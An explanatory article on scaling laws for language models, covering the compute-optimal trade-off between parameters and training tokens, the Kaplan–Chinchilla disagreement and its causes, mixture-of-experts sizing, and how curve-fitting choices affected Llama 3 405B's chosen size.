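# Scaling laws for choosing a model's size: training data, active parameters, training environments and the cost of use

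## What a scaling law is and what makes a model size optimal

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. Researchers train a family of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to sizes that nobody has trained yet. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes how heavily developers rely on them for decisions about large training runs. They do so mainly because of cost. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), points out that a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once. The developer therefore has to choose the size before the run begins. Forecasters extend the same curves to guess how large future models will be.

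### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers it learns during training. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. During training, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

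The loss measures the error in these predictions, so a lower loss is better. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A loss of 2.3 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about one in ten, on a geometric average, and a loss of 1.8 means about one in six.

Lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful, though. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear scaling laws exist only for how the loss on a fixed mixture of text depends on model size and the amount of training text from that mixture. A large model that gets better at predicting random web pages may improve very little at solving new mathematics problems, because such problems are so rare on the web.

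### What training and use cost

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies a number and the product is added to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, so processing one token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Inference, or running a trained model, requires only this computation, which is called the forward pass.

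Training adds a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. For every matrix product in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same cost. One gives the correction for the parameters themselves, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer before. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token, and over the whole run

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It then costs 2 × 10⁹ FLOP for every token it reads or writes in use. Once users have put three times as many tokens through a model as it saw in training, the computation for use has caught up with the computation for training.

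Both rules are approximations set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They leave out part of the computation in attention, the step in which each token draws on the other tokens in the text, and that part grows with the length of the text. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online engineering guide *How To Scale Your Model*, the omitted part exceeds all the other computation only when the text is longer than about eight times the model's internal width, or around 64,000 tokens for a large model. At ordinary training lengths the rule is accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues counted all the operations for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

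The 2N rule is a less complete guide to the cost of use, because a chip must also fetch the parameters from memory before it can multiply by them. In the simplest model in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), the time per token is either the fetching time or the arithmetic time, whichever is longer. Many requests processed together can share one fetch, but with few requests the chip mostly waits for memory. Erdil also observed that, for some models, total spending on inference had by then matched or exceeded the original cost of training, which is why the cost of use often matters in decisions about size.

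### The three-term formula

Scaling laws are built from power laws. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by another fixed factor, whatever the starting values. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a model's parameters multiplied its loss by about 0.95, as long as data and training time did not hold it back. The power law y = A/N^α can be rewritten as log y = log A − α log N, so it appears on a chart with two logarithmic axes as a straight line with slope −α, which people are tempted to extend.

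A pure power law would carry the loss all the way to zero, which cannot happen, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore added a floor, and their formula became the standard form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **E** is the floor: the unpredictability of the text itself, which would defeat even an ideal predictor.
- **A/N^α** is the penalty for a small model. A network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor even after perfect training.
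- **B/D^β** is the penalty for little data. The model has taken a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text.

E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. Their values are specific to the mixture of text, the way it is split into tokens and the training recipe. The formula also assumes that every token comes from text the model has not already trained on, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) makes explicit.

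*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares model size to a telescope's aperture and training data to its exposure time. A wider aperture or a longer exposure brings out fainter detail, and an astronomer with a limited budget has to trade one for the other.

Adding the two penalties separately is a simplification. Kaplan and colleagues had combined size and data inside a single bracket with an exponent on the outside. *Skaling* (2026) uses the same idea in L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, which is the standard form when k = 1. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the standard form fits poorly when N or D is extreme, and that the version with the outer exponent predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model more accurately. The algebra for finding the best size is the same in both versions, because minimizing the bracket also minimizes its k-th power. The recommended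 sizes can still differ because the fitted constants differ.

### One budget, many models

Suppose a developer has 10²¹ FLOP for training. Since 6ND = 10²¹, the product of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D must be about 1.67 × 10²⁰. Any pair with that product uses all the compute, so a model with ten times as many parameters can be trained on only a tenth as many tokens.

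The table shows the formula's results for five such pairs. The constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which re-fitted the data of Hoffmann and colleagues: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Tokens per parameter is D/N, and the figures are rounded.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
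|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 1,670 billion | 16,700 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 2.68 |
| 1 billion | 167 billion | 167 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.34 |
| 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 21 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| 10 billion | 16.7 billion | 1.7 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.36 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 billion | 0.017 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 2.77 |

The smallest model has too few parameters to make good use of its enormous training set, while the largest has plenty of parameters but very little training data. Both do badly because a power law gives diminishing returns, so each further cut to an already small penalty means giving up a lot of the other resource. The loss figures in the top and bottom rows are rough because both rows fall outside the range of 5 to 500 billion tokens covered by the runs used for the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that the formula did badly on five runs with very few tokens per parameter,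 and they left those runs out of their main fit.

Plotting the loss column against the parameter column gives an IsoFLOP curve, which compares runs that all use the same compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets, and every curve had a clear lowest point. The model size at that point is compute-optimal, meaning it gives the lowest loss for that training compute.

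The formula also gives the bottom of the valley directly. Replace D by C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone, and look for the point where a small change in N no longer helps. That happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, the improvement from 1% more parameters exactly offsets the damage from 1% fewer tokens. Solving for N gives

N_opt = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) follows the same steps but leaves the cost per parameter and token unspecified instead of setting it to 6. With the constants above and C = 10²¹, the optimum is about 2.8 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues got 2.86 billion parameters for the same budget by reading the best size off the training curves, without using the formula.

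The best model size grows as the compute budget raised to the power β/(α+β). Here α and β are nearly equal, so the exponent is close to one half. Parameters and tokens should therefore each grow roughly as the square root of compute, and their ratio stays nearly constant. This is the source of the Chinchilla rule, named after the model, of about 20 tokens per parameter.

With training compute fixed, loss changes little over a wide range of model sizes around the optimum. Going from 2.8 billion parameters down to 1 billion raises the loss by only 0.03, while the cost of use per token falls by almost two thirds. That increase still matters, because by the same formula a model of the ideal size could have reached the smaller model's loss of 2.34 with about 70% of the compute. Even so, a developer who expects many users might prefer the smaller model. Overtraining means training a model on more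 tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, usually to make it cheaper to use.

### Active and total parameters

In a dense model, N is a single number because every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them, so it has two sizes. Its active parameters are those that process a given token. They determine the computation per token, so their number is the N in 6ND and 2N. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and they determine how much memory it needs.

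Mixtral 8x7B, a model that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses as a worked example, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. It stores 47 billion parameters and activates about 13 billion. Its arithmetic costs as much as that of a 13-billion-parameter dense model, but its owner needs enough memory for all 47 billion. The sparsity ratio, total divided by active, is about 3.6. (Some papers define sparsity as the inactive share instead, which here would be 72%.)

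When a model has both a total and an active parameter count, each has its own optimum, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that greater sparsity raised the best total count and lowered the best active count at every training budget tested. Memory limits may then determine the choice. The design procedure in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) begins by making the total count as large as the available memory allows.

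### Reinforcement learning and training environments

Models now train by reinforcement learning (RL) as well as by predicting text. In RL, a model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. Rollouts take place in a training environment, which has its own rules, tools and scoring. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in this industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation spreadsheet program in which the model might have to build a table of revenue by region. One such environment can hold hundreds of tasks, but for coding work people often count each task as a separate environment.

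RL affects the choice of model size in two ways that the three-term formula leaves out. First, the model has to generate its own training material, at about 2N FLOP per token before any learning takes place, so a larger model needs more compute for every rollout. Second, the number of useful tasks depends on the model's ability. Common RL methods learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

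### Optimal for what?

The 2.8 billion parameters in the example are optimal only in the sense that they minimise the loss on one mixture of text, with training compute fixed and nothing else constrained. A developer who minimises the combined cost of training and use will choose a smaller model and train it for longer. If only 20 billion tokens of suitable text exist, the best row in the table requires three passes through all of it, which breaks the formula's assumption of fresh data. Limited memory caps the total parameters regardless of the compute budget. In RL, a shortage of good environments can make extra compute useless. The optimal size therefore depends on whether the binding constraint is training compute, unique data, memory, environments or the cost of use.

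## Gopher and Chinchilla: dividing a training budget between size and data

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used rule for choosing a model's size, and it strongly favoured large models. They trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the best size grows as about C^0.73, where C is the training compute, while the number of tokens grows only as C^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Tokens per parameter therefore fall to about a third with every tenfold increase in compute.

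Large models are more sample-efficient than small ones, meaning that they reach a given loss after fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues therefore concluded that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train a very large model and stop long before it has learned all it could. A larger budget would increase the data only modestly, and most of that increase would go into larger batches, a batch being the text that a model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. The number of adjustments would hardly grow. By their exponents, a billionfold increase in compute would multiply the parameters by nearly 4 million and the tokens by about 270, but would not quite double the number of adjustments.

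Developers took the advice. The law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest dense models of the period. Parameter counts varied almost fourfold, while most of the models trained on roughly 300 billion tokens:

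| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |

The law itself implies an even more lopsided split between parameters and data. Porian and colleagues write it as N = 1.3 billion × (C / 8.64 × 10¹⁹)^0.73. At 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to Gopher's budget, it gives about 820 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, or about one token for every seven parameters.

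### Three estimates from 400 runs

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which had built Gopher, doubted the experiments behind Kaplan's law because of their learning rate schedules. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and it normally rises during a short warmup and then decays until the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for almost all their models and had measured losses partway through, while the rate was still high. Those losses were higher than the models would have reached with a schedule made for a shorter run, so training on few tokens looked worse than it is.

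Hoffmann and colleagues therefore matched each learning-rate schedule to the length of its run. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways.

**Training curves.** The Chinchilla paper trained each model size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, and plotted each run's loss against compute. At each of 1,500 compute values, it found the run with the lowest loss and recorded the model's size and the number of tokens it had seen so far. Power laws fitted to these points gave an exponent of 0.50 for both size and data. All the points fell in the last 15% of their runs, which is consistent with the concern that a model does its best only near the end of its learning-rate decay.

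**IsoFLOP curves.** The second method uses only the final losses of runs at nine fixed budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, the researchers fitted a parabola to the losses plotted against model size and took its lowest point as the best size. The real curve may not be symmetrical like a parabola, so this step can shift the estimate. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.51.

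The last method fits the three-term formula to the final losses of all the runs, then derives the best model size and amount of data algebraically. The fit uses a Huber penalty, which grows more slowly than squared error for large errors, so that a few odd runs don't dominate. It gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the best size growing as compute to the power 0.46 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.54. At large budgets, this method recommends smaller models than the other two do. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to curvature in the results, because the best size grew more slowly at high compute and the fit gave high-compute runs more weight.

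All three exponents for size are far from 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on a different collection of web text, where the exponent was 0.50, and on computer code, where it was 0.53.

### Deriving the optimum

The formula for the best size given earlier follows in a few lines. With D replaced by C/(6N), the loss is

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6/C)^β × N^β

At the bottom of the valley the slope is zero:

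−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Moving the first term to the right and multiplying both sides by N^(α+1) gathers the powers of N:

βB × (6/C)^β × N^(α+β) = αA

so that

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

Taking the root gives the earlier formula for N_opt, in which the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). The number of tokens, C/(6N), grows as C^(α/(α+β)). The exponent for size therefore has β in its numerator, and the exponent for tokens has α, the reverse of their places in the loss formula. This is because if α is large, the penalty for a small model shrinks quickly as the model grows, so a small increase in size is enough and most of the new compute is better used on data.

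Chinchilla's budget was 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP, so C/6 is 9.8 × 10²². The result is sensitive to rounding in the exponents, so this calculation uses more precise values. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. The ratio αA/βB is then 137.9/117.0 = 1.178, and raising it to the power 1/0.6241 gives 1.30. The exponent on compute is 0.2849/0.6241 = 0.4565, and (9.8 × 10²²)^0.4565 is 3.13 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying this by 1.30 gives an optimum of 41 billion parameters. Dividing C/6 by that size gives 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 per parameter. With the exponents rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, the same calculation gives 32 billion parameters.

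The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to the same data give 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. The original constants give 41 billion parameters, but under them a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss only 0.003 above the minimum.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods estimated that the best model for Gopher's budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is a quarter of Gopher's size and more than four times its data. They describe the two budgets as equal, though by the 6ND rule Gopher took 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP and Chinchilla about 17% more. With either set of constants, the formula predicts that this extra compute lowers the loss by only about 0.005, out of a total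 gap of 0.03 to 0.05 between the two models.

Chinchilla won on nearly every test:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, 64 examples shown) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
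| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average score also beat the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, which was still more than a year away. Using it took about a quarter as much compute per token, because it had a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

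Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than size and amount of data. It also had a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, a different mixture of the same data sources, and a more precise stored copy of its parameters during training. The new optimizer lowers the loss by itself, so some of the gain isn't due to size. Chinchilla's training text was also four times as long, and therefore more likely to include test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on tests of plain text prediction.

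They ran a more controlled experiment at 10²¹ FLOP, training a 2.80-billion-parameter model, close to their own recommendation, and a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the 4.68 billion they calculated from Kaplan's law. Both models had the same batch size, maximum learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The test probably understated the error in Kaplan's law, because the version of the formula quoted above gives 7.8 billion parameters at this budget, even further from the optimum.

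Hoffmann and colleagues had no such comparison for budgets between 10²¹ FLOP and Gopher's, which was almost 600 times larger. They also warned that their law might still recommend models that are too large, because the best size grew more slowly at high compute.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters match the rule of 20 tokens per parameter exactly. The estimates behind the rule are less uniform. Dividing the optimal tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues report by the number of parameters gives, in tokens per parameter:

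| Parameters | Training curves | IsoFLOP curves | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |

According to the training curves, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays almost constant as the budget grows. With the fitted formula's exponents, 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, the ratio rises with the budget, and at a trillion parameters it is more than four times the rule of thumb of 20. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, it agreed with the other two methods, which is good evidence that 20 was the better reading of these experiments.

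The rule implied that the models of 2020 to 2022 were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A model of GPT-3's size needed between 3.7 and 4.2 trillion tokens, at least twelve times what GPT-3 was trained on. A trillion-parameter model would make sense only for a developer with 21 trillion tokens of text and more than 200 times the compute used to train Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the field should put more of its effort into collecting data.

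People often quote the ratio without its condition, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses: it is optimal only for a fixed training budget.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the mismatched decay of the learning rate. They had shown that a mismatch raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size. Porian and colleagues tested this by copying the main features of Kaplan's set-up, getting a similar law, and then correcting the suspected faults. They used more than 900 training runs, with 16 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2.

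| Set-up | Exponent for size (RefinedWeb) | Exponent for size (OpenWebText2) | Best size at 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Final layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Decay also matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Final layer, warmup and optimizer settings corrected, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

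The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues reached that figure by correcting for batch size. Their raw fit gave 0.88, as Porian and colleagues point out.

The largest shift came from omitting the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both size and compute, along with the embeddings, the parameters that turn each incoming token into a list of numbers. The omission hid roughly 10% of the total in the largest models of the 2024 experiment and roughly 90% in the smallest. It divides a model's size and its compute by the same factor, so on a logarithmic chart of best size against compute, each point moves down and to the left along a line of slope one. The points for small models move furthest, so a line through the shifted points has a slope between the true 0.5 and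 one.

Porian and colleagues next corrected the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. In Kaplan's schedule it lasted 3,000 training steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For the smallest models, that was at least as long as the ideal training run, so they had to train on too many tokens to finish it. The measured best number of tokens therefore grew only slowly with compute, which made the best model size appear to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

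Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, though Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this step important. It made little difference because Kaplan's schedule was built for 131 billion tokens, and the best run at each budget in this experiment used no more than 10 billion. By then the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%.

The remaining gap came from optimizer settings that suited large models better than small ones. With Kaplan's fixed batch of about half a million tokens, a small model's weights were updated only a few hundred times in its compute-optimal run. Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size, kept the learning rate constant after warmup, and got an exponent of almost exactly 0.5. Decaying the learning rate still lowers the loss, but the best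 split between size and data doesn't depend on it.

The last figure in the table is extrapolated from budgets more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, yet it is within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Its 95% interval of 70 to 86 billion parameters accounts for uncertainty in the power-law fit but can't rule out the curvature that Hoffmann and colleagues saw at larger scale.

Pearce and Song reached part of the same explanation mostly on paper. From the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had listed, they worked out how the total parameter count depends on the count without embeddings:

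N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

A model with 1 million parameters outside its embeddings has nearly 5 million inside them. At 10 million the split is about even, and at 1 billion the embeddings add less than 5%. Pearce and Song put this relation between the two counts into the Chinchilla loss formula, simulated training curves over Kaplan's range of sizes, and fitted a power law without the embeddings. They got an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. Without the embeddings, the true relation is a curve whose exponent approaches Chinchilla's as models grow. Fitting a power law to the small-model end of that curve gives something close to Kaplan's law.

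They then trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Pearce and Song also explained a second disagreement, over how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model's loss falls as C^(−0.057), while in the refitted Chinchilla formula the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.178). Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it includes the loss that no model can remove, which makes progress look slower. When Pearce and Song fitted a formula without a floor to their simulated small models, again leaving out the embeddings, the exponent shrank to between −0.066 and −0.069.

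Pearce and Song call the counting of parameters the primary cause, but in the 900 runs it accounts for less than half of the shift. Part of the difference arises because Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, which already included Kaplan's correction for batch size, while Porian and colleagues began with the raw 0.88. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but left the counting and the warmup unchanged, they got 0.717. Their account is fuller because it covers the warmup and is based on about a thousand times as much compute. Neither group found that decay explains the disagreement.

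Differences in training text may still play a small part. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the text's quality. Porian and colleagues later got 0.518 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, because the collection holds only about 30 billion tokens.

### The bug story of 2026

The schedule explanation has nevertheless resurfaced in a July 2026 news article, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, which reports a blog post by Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI when Kaplan's law appeared. Almeida claims that the original law was wrong because of a bug, not a difference in method. According to the article, every model had the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens. Progress flattened as the learning rate shrank to zero towards the end, and the researchers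 took this as a sign that more data would not help.

The 900 runs are evidence that this was not the main cause, because the runs that determined the best sizes ended long before the learning rate had fallen noticeably. The fixed schedule did affect the results badly, but through its warmup. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a related explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues went wrong by extrapolating from early training instead of from runs trained to convergence. That can't explain the difference between the two studies, since Hoffmann and colleagues didn't train to convergence either.

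*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) also discusses how to reconcile the two laws. According to 新智元, it goes through the mainstream explanation, that the two groups counted parameters differently, which agrees with the 2024 work.

The same article quotes Sander Dieleman of DeepMind, who thinks the error probably led the industry to waste a great deal of compute on oversized, undertrained models. The loss formula gives a rough estimate of this waste for Gopher. With the refitted constants, a model with the best balance of size and training data would have reached Gopher's loss using about half of Gopher's compute. With the original constants, it would have used about a third. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the constants.

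## Llama 3 405B: how the fitting method changes the answer

Llama 3 is a family of dense language models that Meta released in 2024, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. To choose that size, Meta repeated Chinchilla's IsoFLOP experiment on its own text and arrived at about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla figure. Some of the difference probably comes from how Meta fitted its curves.

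*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of its flagship model, for which it had a compute budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its researchers first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, at budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and measured their losses on held-out text. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to loss against the number of training tokens, and its lowest point gave the best number of tokens. A power law fitted to these points gave the best number of tokens as about 0.29 × C^0.53, where C is the training compute in FLOP. Extending it to the full budget gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter.

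An exponent given to two decimal places is not precise enough to reuse that formula. At Meta's budget, an exponent of 0.53 gives 10.5 trillion tokens, while 0.537, the value that *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes from the same work, gives 15.8 trillion.

The flagship's compute budget was 3,800 times Meta's largest experimental budget, so the figure of 40 tokens per parameter, which a later forecast of model sizes uses, depends heavily on extrapolation. An exponent of 0.537 for tokens leaves 0.463 for parameters, so tokens per parameter grow with compute, C, as C^0.074. The same fit gives about 14 tokens per parameter at Meta's smallest experimental budget and 23 at its largest, so Meta's answer was close to Chinchilla's within the range it tested.

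Meta found that its IsoFLOP curves became flatter around the minimum as compute grew. It concluded that small changes in the balance between parameters and training tokens would hardly affect the flagship model's performance, and it chose 405 billion parameters. By the 6ND rule, its compute budget then allows about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

Meta also used the small runs to forecast the flagship's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers first related compute to the probability that a model gives the correct answers. They then related that probability to accuracy, using older Llama 2 models as well. The forecast was only slightly too low. This is good evidence that the extrapolated performance was about right, but weak evidence that 405 billion parameters was the best size, because models of quite different sizes would have performed almost equally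 well.

### Fitting a parabola to a lopsided curve

Czech and colleagues tested the parabola method on noise-free losses calculated from a known three-term formula, with every set of model sizes centred on the true optimum. The method recovered the optimum almost perfectly when the exponents α and β were equal, but gave the wrong optimum when they differed.

A short expansion shows why. Let w = ln(N/N_opt), so that w is zero at the best size. Along an IsoFLOP curve the penalty for size shrinks as e^(−αw), while the penalty for data grows as e^(βw). If P is the penalty for size at the optimum, then near it

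L ≈ L_min + ½αP(α+β) × [w² + (β−α)w³/3]

The w³ term makes one side of the valley steeper than the other, and a parabola can match only the w² term. Least squares partly compensates by shifting the parabola sideways. For 15 sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1/k and k times the optimum, the shift in ln N is about 0.11 × (α−β) × (ln k)². It is zero when α and β are equal and grows with the range of sizes. Because the shift doesn't depend on the compute budget, every estimated optimum is wrong by the same factor, so the fitted exponent is still correct but the constant in front of it is wrong.

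Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, an earlier web version of the work, lists the resulting errors in the best number of tokens at 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Range of sizes, relative to the optimum | α = 0.34, β = 0.28 (Chinchilla) | α = 0.465, β = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 2 | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 | −1.3% | −6.5% |
| 1/8 to 8 | −2.9% | −13.9% |
| 1/16 to 16 | −5.1% | −23.1% |

Besides unequal exponents and a wide range of sizes, Czech and colleagues examine a third source of error, off-centre sampling. Researchers don't know the optimum in advance, so they may test mostly models that are too small or too large. The exponent is again unaffected if they miss the centre by the same factor at every budget, but if that factor changes as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong and the error increases the further they extrapolate. Narrowing the range of sizes reduces the error from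 lopsidedness but increases the error from off-centre sampling. In simulations that combined the two problems, the estimated number of tokens was off by up to 35%.

### What the error may have cost Meta

Czech and colleagues read the Llama 3 runs off Meta's published chart and fitted parabolas to them, which gave an exponent of 0.5368, matching Meta's. They then fitted the three-term formula directly to the same points. Compared with that fit, the parabolas overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. Adjusting Meta's 16.55 trillion tokens accordingly puts the optimum near 10 trillion tokens and 610 billion parameters, or 17 tokens per parameter.

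They estimated the cost of the mistake by calculating how much less compute would have reached the same loss with the best split. The saving was 6.5% of the budget, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. The dollar figure looks low. It assumes $2 per hour for an H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used, and implies that the whole run cost about $21 million. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports around 400 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, the run would take 26 million chip-hours and cost $53 million, so the saving would be about $3.4 million.

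The lopsidedness of the curve explains very little of the 6.5% waste. Llama 3's fitted exponents are nearly equal, and when Czech and colleagues simulated an experiment on the fitted surface, with sampling that drifted off centre, the waste was only 0.2%. Most of the 6.5% disappeared when they removed badly off-centre points from the real data and dropped whole budgets whose curves were too flat to have a clear minimum. After that, the parabolas and the direct fit nearly agreed. Meta might therefore have avoided most of the waste by placing its small runs better, without changing its method. The same filtering helped less on the Chinchilla data, where it reduced the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

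The 6.5% figure also depends on the direct fit being accurate at 3,800 times the compute of its largest run. Czech and colleagues assume throughout that the three-term formula is correct. Only a second full-sized training run could settle whether 610 billion parameters would have been better.

### Searching two constants instead of five

Direct fitting has a reputation for instability because an optimizer has to find five constants at once. Near the best fit, the error depends strongly on α and β but barely on A and B. In one example from Czech and colleagues, the error curved about 3.5 × 10¹¹ times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest. An optimizer can easily stop after minimizing the error along the steep directions, while A and B are still wrong.

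Their remedy is variable projection. Once α and β are fixed, the predicted loss is a weighted sum of 1, N^(−α) and D^(−β), and ordinary least squares finds the best weights E, A and B exactly. The search therefore only has to cover α and β, and the ratio of curvatures in the example falls to about 11. The search can also be much more thorough, because 1,024 starting points allow 32 values for each of the two exponents, compared with four for each constant when searching over all five.

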